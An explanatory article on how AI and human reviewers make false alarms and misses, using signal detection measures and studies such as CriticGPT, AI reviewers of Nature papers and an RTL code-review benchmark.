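# False alarms and misses: how AI critics err, how human reviewers err, and what it does to oversight

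## What two mistakes can a critic make, and how are they measured?

A critic is a person or an AI system that examines a piece of work and reports flaws in it, decides whether to accept or reject it, or does both. Examples include a journal referee, an engineer who reviews a colleague's code, and a program that marks a language model's answer to a maths problem right or wrong. Each flaw the critic reports, real or not, is a finding, and its overall decision to accept or reject the work is a verdict. A critic can make two kinds of mistake. It raises a false alarm when it reports a flaw that does not exist or rejects sound work, and it makes a miss when it overlooks a real flaw or accepts flawed work.

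AI systems now do much of this checking, because other AI systems produce work faster than people can read it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap in software, where the volume of machine-written code soon exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. By October 2025, the reviewer that OpenAI trained in response was handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that human reviewers were only skimming many changes. The company put an AI reviewer on nearly every pull request, and the share receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A count of comments doesn't show whether that rise came from real bugs that hurried reviewers used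 to miss or from complaints about correct code.

### The table and its rates

Every item that a critic accepts or rejects falls into one of four cells.

| | Critic objects | Critic accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is flawed** | Hit | Miss |
| **Work is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate, also called recall, is hits divided by all flawed items, and the miss rate is misses divided by the same total. The false alarm rate is false alarms divided by all sound items. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are right. The base rate is the share of incoming work that is flawed, which does not depend on the critic.

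Busy people notice precision because it determines how often following up an objection turns up a real problem, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a critic with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate reviews 1,000 items from a careless source, then 1,000 from a careful one.

| | 200 of 1,000 flawed | 20 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 180 | 18 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
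| All objections | 260 | 116 |
| Precision | 69% | 16% |

The critic's error rates are the same in both columns. In the second, sound items outnumber flawed ones so heavily that false alarms on a tenth of the sound items far outnumber hits on nine tenths of the flawed ones. This critic's hits and false alarms are equal, at 90 each, when the base rate is 10%. So if the systems producing the work improve while the critic's error rates stay the same, its objections will look less and less reliable to the people who read them.

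Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not reflect the change, because it is 90% in both columns. A critic that accepted everything without reading it would score 80% in the first column and 98% in the second.

The base rate also affects how accurate an AI critic's scores are. Developers often report the fraction of a model's answers that an AI critic marks correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a critic that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are right, the critic passes 60% of them. If 95% are right, it passes 87%. This critic's score overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%.

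### "False positive" means two opposite things

Authors disagree about which verdict counts as "positive". Some follow medicine, where a positive result means disease, so for them an objection is positive and a false positive is a false alarm. Researchers who train models tend to treat "correct" as the positive verdict because it earns a reward, so their false positive is a miss.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers used in training, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), on testing such checkers, uses the term the same way. However, a paper's subject does not determine which usage it follows. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) studies code review but gives correct code the positive label, so a model's rejection of working code counts as a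 "false negative". By contrast, *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026), which tests models on long documents with planted contradictions, uses "false positive" for a defect reported in a clean document.

| Source | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi | Miss | False alarm |
| *Before the Model Learns the Bug* | Miss | False alarm |
| Jin and Chen | Miss | False alarm |
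| Fukui | False alarm | Miss |

Other terms also vary in meaning. Lee and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the chance of accepting a correct answer. In machine learning it is often another word for recall, and in psychology it means the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, a test of AI reviewers on hardware code, uses the abbreviation FAR for the false acceptance rate, which is a miss rate, while a psychologist would read it as the false alarm rate.

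### Discrimination and threshold

A critic with more hits than its rival may be better at seeing flaws, or it may just object more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, can tell these apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain the reasoning in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each item gives the observer some amount of evidence, which for a critic is how suspicious the work looks. Flawed items look more suspicious than sound ones on average, but both kinds vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The critic sets a threshold and objects to everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but also leads the critic to object to more sound work. A critic can raise its hit rate while cutting its false alarm rate only if the curves overlap less.

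Two numbers capture this:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion p into a point on a bell curve with its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where z(p) is the point with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first measure, d' (read "d-prime"), is the gap between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures discrimination, so a critic with a d' of 0 cannot tell flawed work from sound. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A critic with a negative c leans toward objecting and one with a positive c leans toward accepting, though Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula, which reverses the interpretation. *Sensitivity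 or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models that must decide when to act.

The critic in the base-rate example has z scores of 1.28 for hits and −1.28 for false alarms. Its d' is therefore 2.56 and its c is 0, which means it has no bias toward flagging or not flagging. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the curves are two standard deviations apart and the threshold is half a standard deviation below the midpoint. Moving the threshold to half a standard deviation above the midpoint swaps the false-alarm and miss rates.

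| | Threshold below midpoint | Threshold above midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 93% | 69% |
| Miss rate | 7% | 31% |
| False alarm rate | 31% | 7% |
| d' | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| c | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The critic on the left is strict, meaning that its false alarm rate is higher than its miss rate, and the one on the right is lenient, meaning the reverse. Both tell flawed work from sound work equally well. The sign of c always matches these labels. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, so z(miss rate) = −z(hit rate), which makes c = ½[z(miss rate) − z(false alarm rate)]. So c is negative exactly when the false alarm rate is higher than the miss rate.

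On a test set that is half flawed, both critics get 81% of items right, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. With 200 flawed items in 1,000, the strict critic's accuracy drops to 74% and the lenient one's rises to 88%. Error counts can also mislead. With only 20 flawed items in 1,000, the lenient critic misses 6 and raises 65 false alarms, which makes it look too quick to flag items. The labels "strict" and "lenient" therefore have to be based on error rates, not counts.

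It is important to distinguish problems of threshold from problems of discrimination because they need different fixes. Quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a drift in threshold, and that diagnosis led to remedies that would not help an inspector who could no longer see the faults.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a comparable drift in AI critics. Five language models audited restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's criteria or broke exactly one, and the critics could always see a customer review that revealed the broken criterion. The study varied how the recommending model's reasoning was presented to the critics: not at all, as a short summary, as a detailed walk-through, or as a walk-through with an added claim to have double-checked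 one criterion. With no reasoning shown, the critics caught 99% of the bad recommendations and rejected 39% of the good ones. With the detailed walk-through, they caught 100% and rejected 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and c moved from −0.94 to −1.59. In this version of the test, the reviews had no labels saying which restaurant they described; adding labels sharply reduced false alarms.

Chen and colleagues report that d' stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, and conclude that the critics had become more suspicious but no less able. The rise in false alarms is well supported, but the exact value of d' is less certain because z is infinite at a hit rate of 100%, so analysts have to adjust the counts before computing d'. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. There were about 285 bad recommendations at each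 level of detail, and a single extra miss at the detailed level would have lowered d' by about a third of a point.

The critics in Fukui's experiment erred in the other direction, mostly failing to raise objections. Teams of models, each member seeing only some sections, reviewed contracts and specifications for contradictions between distant passages. Across five successive Anthropic set-ups, the miss rate fell from 94% to 74% while the false alarm rate on clean documents rose from 1% to 9%. Fukui interprets this as a single shift in the threshold, with c falling from 1.86 to 0.96. That interpretation is plausible but weakly supported. Fukui devised the analysis after collecting the data, with 24 clean-document runs per model, and d' varied between 0.12 and 0.66, so these critics could barely tell flawed documents from clean ones. Four models from other developers had a d' below zero. Their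 c values have no useful meaning, because moving a threshold can't separate flawed documents from clean ones when the underlying evidence is worthless.

Both measures also assume that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. If the widths differ, d' changes with the threshold even when the critic's ability to detect flaws stays the same. A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test this assumption, but an evaluator can get more pairs by asking the critic to rate its suspicion on a scale and calculating both rates at each cut-off. The line through these points, called the receiver operating characteristic, shows how the hit rate changes with the false-alarm rate.

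The right threshold depends on how much more harmful a miss is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculated that the extra false alarms that came with the detailed account were worthwhile only if a miss was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. They assumed that half the work is flawed. If only 2% were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be more than 700 times as harmful.

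### What a test set has to contain

A test made up only of flawed work can measure a critic's misses but not its false alarms. A critic that rejects everything unread will score 100% on it. The false alarm rate is undefined because there are no sound items to divide by, so *Before the Model Learns the Bug* reports the rate in that case as not applicable rather than zero. Trębacz and colleagues ran into a related limit when they tested their reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed. When the reviewer raised something new, the test could not show whether it was a discovery or a false alarm.

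Adding sound work supplies the missing denominator, but the sound work must be comparable to the flawed work. If the sound programs are short and the flawed ones long, a critic that rejects long programs will appear to detect bugs. Matched pairs prevent this. Jin and Chen took more than 700 programming tasks and gave each one a correct program and a buggy program written to the same requirement, so a critic's reaction to the requirement cannot explain why it accepts one and rejects the other. Fukui's clean documents were the flawed ones with the contradictions removed. Mahmud built 114 pairs of hardware modules on the same principle and showed the critic one module at a time. This matters because a critic that sees both members of a pair can pick the more suspicious one without needing a threshold, so the test measures discrimination but not the critic's lean toward objecting or accepting.

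Half the items in a set of matched pairs are flawed, so precision measured on it is a poor guide to precision in real use. The critic with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate has a precision of 90% on matched pairs, but only 16% on the stream with 20 flawed items in 1,000. The hit rate and the false alarm rate carry over better, provided the flaws and the sound work in the test resemble those in real use.

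### Findings and verdicts need separate scores

An evaluator can fill all four cells of the table when a critic gives one verdict per item. If the critic lists findings instead, one cell stays empty, because nobody can count the flaws it could have invented but didn't. The false alarm rate can't be calculated without that count, so evaluators use precision, the share of findings that are right, and recall, the share of real flaws that the critic found. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the real flaws, which a working software team doesn't have, unlike an experimenter who planted them.

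Anthropic states that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. This figure is one minus precision, as the engineers judge it. It doesn't measure how often the tool flags sound pull requests or how many bugs it misses, and it doesn't count a wrong finding as incorrect if an engineer ignores it without marking it. Even with high precision per finding, many reports can contain errors. If 90% of findings are right and the errors are independent, a report with ten findings has about a 65% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

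The two scores can contradict each other on the same item. A critic may reject a flawed program for a bug that isn't there and miss the real one, which counts as a hit when scored by verdict but as a false alarm and a miss when scored by findings. Chen and colleagues checked for this by counting "right-reason hits", rejections that named the criterion actually broken, and these made up 98% of the hits. The check matters most with strict critics, because a critic that rejects nearly everything will reject nearly all flawed work whether or not it has seen what is wrong.

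The harm from either error depends on how the critic's output is used. A critic can advise a person, who can investigate a finding and reject it. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, leaves the approval of changes to people. A critic can also argue before a judge, meaning a person or model that hears one or more critics or debaters and then decides. Or its verdict can reward a model in training without anyone reading it first, in which case the critic serves as a verifier. Trębacz and colleagues build separate critics for advice and for training. They tolerate an over-sensitive critic in training, but accept some loss of recall in the one that advises engineers to keep false alarms down.

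## How do AI and human reviewers differ when they examine the same work?

The clearest case of AI critics over-reporting mistakes and people under-reporting them dates from June 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compared CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code, with people the company paid to review the same code. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest, but the way the researchers measured it is still relevant to later comparisons.

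### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

OpenAI wanted a critic because it trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook a bug, training rewards buggy code.

The test used two sets of short answers consisting mostly of Python. For one set, contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. The other set contained answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem.

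Both sets of bugs are biased. Checking the inserted bugs against an AI critic made them harder for models to find, but CriticGPT had trained mostly on bugs of this kind, which gave it an advantage. The bugs in the other set occurred naturally, but a person had already caught every one, so the set leaves out the kinds of bugs people tend to miss.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

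Other contractors then rated the critiques, each of which was a whole review that usually contained several findings. They saw four critiques of the same code side by side, along with a description of the known bug, and did not know who or what had written each one. They used scales from 1 to 7 to judge whether a critique caught the known bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained at least one nitpick (a complaint too small to be useful) or invented problem, and how good it was overall.

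On the inserted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught many more than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. ChatGPT had no special training on inserted bugs, so such training can't explain its result. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

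The models also nitpicked and invented bugs far more often than the contractors. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues call its rate "still quite high". This evidence is weaker than the evidence on bugs caught, because raters agreed much less on questions such as whether a critique contained nitpicks than on whether it had caught the known bug. Raters also had to say whether a critique contained at least one invented problem, and that question counts against longer critiques.

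The researchers give three reasons, in order of importance, why experienced contract programmers missed so much in fifty minutes: they wrote shorter reviews, they often lacked knowledge of a particular library, and some of the bugs were hard to find. The length of a review depends partly on how readily the reviewer objects. Throughout the project, a critique's chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims it made, and the models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. Some of the models' lead over people may therefore come from objecting more readily.

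### What people did with a critic's findings

Some contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. They mainly filtered its comments, often keeping them unchanged or deleting them, and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer spurious findings, though still more than those of people working alone. Raters preferred the edited critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unassisted ones at least as often. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes in their ratings after seeing invented bugs.

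An earlier experiment at OpenAI produced a more favourable result. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human criticism of short summaries. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either without help or after being shown eight findings from the model. Some summaries came from the model, some from people trying to write a good summary, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

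Reviewers found 45% of the hidden flaws with the model's help and 27% without it. To check whether assisted reviewers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the researchers had the people who wrote the misleading summaries judge each finding. They accepted 71% of findings from assisted reviewers and 73% from unassisted ones. Valid findings per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance. So the extra findings were about as reliable as the ones people made unaided, even though the model's own findings were less helpful than human ones.

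With help, reviewers also criticised 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The hidden flaws suggest that much of this extra severity was deserved, but the study had no independent list of flaws in the model's summaries to check this against.

CriticGPT's best-known result has a similar gap. The researchers ran the critic over a large part of ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly poor rating.

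The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general, so the two are not directly comparable. If CriticGPT flagged half of all the answers, its findings led to downgrades for 12% of them, twice the rate for a second human review. If it flagged a quarter, the figure is 6% and the advantage disappears, unless people would also have found problems in the answers it passed. The result does show that CriticGPT found real problems that a human rater had overlooked, but about three in four of its objections led to no substantial change, because the problem was either trivial or nonexistent.

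The critic gave little help on harder material. In a side experiment, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running either. Comments from an early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many attempts to find the solutions but only one critique of each.

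Both OpenAI teams also compared the flaws a model can detect with those it can describe. Saunders and colleagues measured how well their models could tell flawed summaries from sound ones and how well they could name the flaw. The gap did not clearly close as models grew, which suggests that the models could detect some flaws they did not report. McAleese and colleagues found the reverse in some cases. They trained a classifier to detect tampering in code, and critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong. A critic's verdict can therefore miss a flaw that its findings would have caught, and vice versa.

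### Force Sampling Beam Search

If longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented ones, someone has to decide how long a critique should be. OpenAI made the length adjustable with a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. It relies on the format of CriticGPT's output, in which each finding quotes, or "highlights", a passage of the answer and then comments on it. It also uses the reward model from CriticGPT's training, which predicts how highly a contractor would rate a critique.

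1. The program writes the mark that opens a highlight, which forces the model to pick a passage and comment on it. It samples four versions of the critique from this point.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end-of-text marker from each of these, along with the last paragraph if that paragraph has no highlight. It opens another highlight, samples four continuations of each version, and again keeps the best two of the eight.
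4. It repeats step 3 until it has done four rounds of sampling in all. The first round produces 4 critiques and the other three produce 8 each, for a total of 28.
5. From all 28, it selects the critique with the highest value of

score = reward + λ × number of highlights

The length bonus, λ, is the amount each highlight adds to a critique's score. Suppose one critique has a reward of 1.0 and two highlights, and another has a reward of 0.4 and five highlights. With λ at 0.1, the first scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. Raising λ to 0.3 puts the second ahead, 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers tried four values of λ, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights per critique. Most of their results use the value that gives four.

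Plotting the share of comprehensive critiques against the rate of spurious findings at each setting of λ gives a curve that plays much the same role as the receiver operating characteristic described earlier. Changing λ moves the critic along the curve, while a better critic has a better curve. ChatGPT with the same search became more comprehensive, but no setting made it very precise. CriticGPT without the search was more precise than ChatGPT but less comprehensive on the natural bugs. Teams of people working with CriticGPT did better than any point on the models' curve because the people deleted spurious findings without losing many real ones, a gain in discrimination that no value of λ could have produced.

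A developer cannot tell from the curve alone which point to choose. The researchers write that they "do not currently know what balance is optimal" for helping people who rate answers in RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which they judged far too expensive. They instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but noted that a critic might introduce consistent errors of its own into the ratings. OpenAI later deployed a code reviewer that gave up some recall for precision, but it advises engineers rather than raters, and misses and false alarms have different consequences for them.

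### Referees and AI reviewers on 82 scientific papers

Researchers can plant bugs in code, but they can't plant flaws in a large number of real scientific manuscripts that have already been through peer review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts review the reviews. They collected 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, for which the journal had published the referees' reports and the authors had posted the original manuscript. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, with the publisher's sites blocked.

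The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 single findings, which 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating. A scientist first judged whether a finding was correct. They then rated the significance of each correct finding from 0 to 2 and, for those rated above 0, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A correct finding counted as "fully positive" if it was rated 2 for significance and had enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

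| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human. They were correct slightly more often than the lowest-rated human, but the margins were small enough to be due to chance. Their correct findings were more significant on average than the top-rated human's, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI critics nitpick. On the fully positive measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the top-rated human, and the other two were not statistically distinguishable from that reviewer.

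When two scientists rated the same finding, they disagreed about whether it was correct 14% of the time, about as often as scientists judged an AI finding to be wrong. A single "incorrect" label is therefore often open to dispute, though averages over hundreds of findings are steadier.

Of the scientists' 260 comments on the AI reviewers' weaknesses, 54 concerned ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for instance, criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The detail was absent, but the collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material in-house. Another 46 comments concerned excessive demands, and 37 concerned claims that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted a paper on air quality for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript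 devoted an equation and several lines to that correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way these systems summarise earlier material when they run out of room for it. The air-quality objection is clearly a false alarm, but the particle physics objection is one only if the field's own standard decides what counts as a flaw.

About 26% of the AI reviewers' findings matched nothing raised by the paper's human referees. The scientists judged 81.8% of these unmatched findings correct, against 84.4% of the matched ones, a difference that could be chance. The unmatched findings were somewhat less likely to receive the top rating for significance. Some came from checks that referees seldom do. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had checked a paper's equations against its code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it takes too long.

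AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms more often than human referees did. Among all possible pairs of findings from two human referees of the same paper, 3.4% made the same criticism of the same thing. For two AI reviewers the figure was 20.9%. Part of the gap comes from list length, because the researchers capped each AI review at five findings and set no limit for people. Longer lists have a lower match rate even when they share the same proportion of findings. Two lists of four that share half their findings match on 2 of 16 pairs (12.5%), while two lists of ten that share half match on 5 of 100 (5%). But list length doesn't explain the whole gap. AI reviews had about four findings and human reviews about nine, yet an AI finding had on average about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a human finding had about 0.3 in another referee's. Reviewers that raise the same points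 also tend to overlook the same ones, so adding a second AI reviewer reduces misses by less than adding a second person does.

The cap may also have inflated the AI reviewers' precision, since a reviewer limited to five findings can leave out its doubtful ones. The researchers' follow-up benchmark, PeerReview Bench, is relevant here and uses an AI judge in place of the scientists. Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's findings that the judge considers fully positive, and recall is the share of the referees' fully positive findings that the AI reviewer also raised.

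| AI reviewer | Findings per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, limit of 5 | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, limit of 15 | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, limit of 5 | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAIReview, no limit | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, limit of 5 | 4.2 | 53% | 38% |

Raising GPT-5.4's limit brought in many more of the referees' points without lowering precision. OpenAIReview, a separate reviewing service that uses Claude Opus 4.7, produced four times as many findings as Opus 4.7 did under the five-item limit. Its recall was two points higher and its precision fourteen points lower. The two systems differ in more than their limits, so the limit alone may not explain the drop in precision. The precision figures are also probably too high, because the AI judge passed 89% of GPT-5.2's findings in the benchmark, while the scientists had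 rated only 60% of that model's findings fully positive. Comparisons between rows are safer. Under the same limit of five, one model was very precise but missed most of the referees' points, while nearly half of another model's findings were wrong or trivial.

### How reliable are human inspectors?

Professional software inspection gives a baseline from before AI critics existed, and its reviewers raised many objections. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections of a compiler that Lucent Technologies engineers were building for telephone switches. Eleven experienced developers did most of the reviewing. Each reviewer read the code alone and noted suspected defects, then the team met to agree on a list. The code's author tried to fix everything on the list, which gave the researchers a practical way to classify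 the findings.

Of the issues that remained after the meetings, 22% led to no change, and the researchers counted these as false alarms. Another 60% led to changes in style or readability, and 18% were true defects, such as a failure to do what the design required. Of the issues that reviewers noted on their own beforehand, only 13% were true defects. So the precision of these inspections was 18% if only true defects count, and 78% if changes in style or readability also count. Any claim that AI critics are less precise than people depends on which standard is used and whether it is the same for both.

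The hit rate in the Lucent data is unknown because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The researchers considered estimating the total from the overlap between inspectors' findings, as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. But the method needs some overlap, and these inspectors often found completely different defects. The *Nature* study later showed that scientific referees also tend to find different problems.

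Planting flaws in the work solves that problem. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people, most of them professional developers, a 160-line Java change with two security holes. The code wrote a user's password to an error log and protected passwords with MD5, a method attackers can break. The researchers told some participants only to review the code and the others to look for security problems.

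| Instruction | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 61% |

Telling reviewers in one sentence to look for security problems raised their hit rate by more than most of the gaps between people and AI critics reported in this section. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain. Among participants told only to review the code, those who missed the password leak most often said they had been concentrating on something else, such as the code's structure. Those told to look for security problems mostly said they had overlooked it. Many misses in the first group therefore came from where people directed their attention, so an AI critic told to look for bugs starts with an advantage over such reviewers. The instruction may also have lowered the reviewers' threshold for reporting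 a problem, and hit rates alone can't show how much of the gain came with extra false alarms.

### How far does the contrast hold?

Whether AI critics over-report more than people depends on whether one counts false alarms per finding or per review. The *Nature* study has data for both. Dividing its totals by the 109 sets of ratings (two scientists rated 27 of the papers) gives these rough figures for an average review.

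| Reviewer | Findings | Wrong findings | Fully positive findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 10.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 |
| Lowest-rated human | 7.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Each AI review contained no more wrong findings than the best human review, and about half as many as the worst. The best human review contained about twice as many fully positive findings as any AI review. This reverses the pattern in the CriticGPT experiment, where the models wrote more than people did. The limit of five findings probably explains much of the reversal, so the operator of an AI critic can largely control over-reporting.

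The choice of human reviewer matters as much. A scientist picked the top-rated referee from up to three after reading all the reviews, but an editor sending out a manuscript can't know in advance who that will be. The top-rated human scores 13 points higher on correctness than the lowest-rated, and the three AI reviewers fall between them, within about 4 points of one another. AI critics therefore raise more false alarms than the best referees, but it is unproven that they raise more than the worst. OpenAI's contractors were a different comparison group. McAleese and colleagues say the contractors represent the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, and think it "surely possible" to find people who would have outperformed the models.

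People do under-report, as the slogan says, but this does little to distinguish them from AI. In the *Nature* study, both missed most of the points that a human referee had raised. A second human referee raised about 26% of them, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27%, although the AI made fewer than half as many findings as the human. The three AI reviewers together covered 46%.

None of these comparisons gave people and AI critics the same set of work known to be sound. Every item in CriticGPT's test sets contained a bug, and the *Nature* manuscripts were drafts in which referees had found plenty to criticise. The studies can show what share of a critic's findings were wrong, but not how often either kind of critic would reject sound work.

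## When do AI critics reject sound work?

Two studies from 2026 gave AI critics matched pairs of sound and flawed code, which shows how often the critics reject sound work. Most critics in both studies were strict. Neither study tested human reviewers on the same code.

### Twelve models on hardware code

In November 2026 Mahmud tested twelve models on register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through a digital circuit at each tick of its clock. Engineers write this code in Verilog or its extension SystemVerilog and normally check it by simulating the circuit. Simulation takes time and requires someone to write tests, so a critic that could find bugs just by reading the code would be useful.

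In 97 of the 114 pairs in RTLReviewBench, the bug is a mistake a language model made while writing the module. Engineers planted the other 17 bugs. The critic had the module's specification but could not run anything, and it returned a verdict, a confidence level and a short reason.

Together, the twelve models raised 325 false alarms in 1,368 readings of sound modules and made 59 misses in 1,368 readings of buggy ones. The last column below gives the median length of each model's correct answers in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

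| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (extended thinking) | 2.6% | 1.8% | 555 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 477 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 903 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 384 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 431 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 620 |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 874 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 70 |
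| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 79 |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differ almost entirely in their false alarm rates. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, made 30 of the 59 misses. Its d' is only about 0.9, so its main problem is telling buggy work from sound work, and moving its threshold would not help much.

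The strongest models are nearly balanced between false alarms and misses. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected two sound modules and passed four buggy ones. That is very slightly lenient, but six errors are too few to establish a lean either way. One of its false alarms was arguably not an error. All twelve models rejected that module because its output contradicts the specification for one combination of inputs. The module counts as sound because the tests that came with it don't catch the discrepancy.

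The length of the models' answers fits the results better than their age does. Several of the strict models are old (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini date from April 2025 and Llama 3.3 from 2024), but GPT-5.4 is newer than o4-mini and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The five models that wrote fewer than 100 tokens all rejected more than a quarter of the sound modules, while the seven that wrote more than 380 all rejected less than a sixth. The terse models may be weaker in other ways too, so the table can't show that terseness is the cause.

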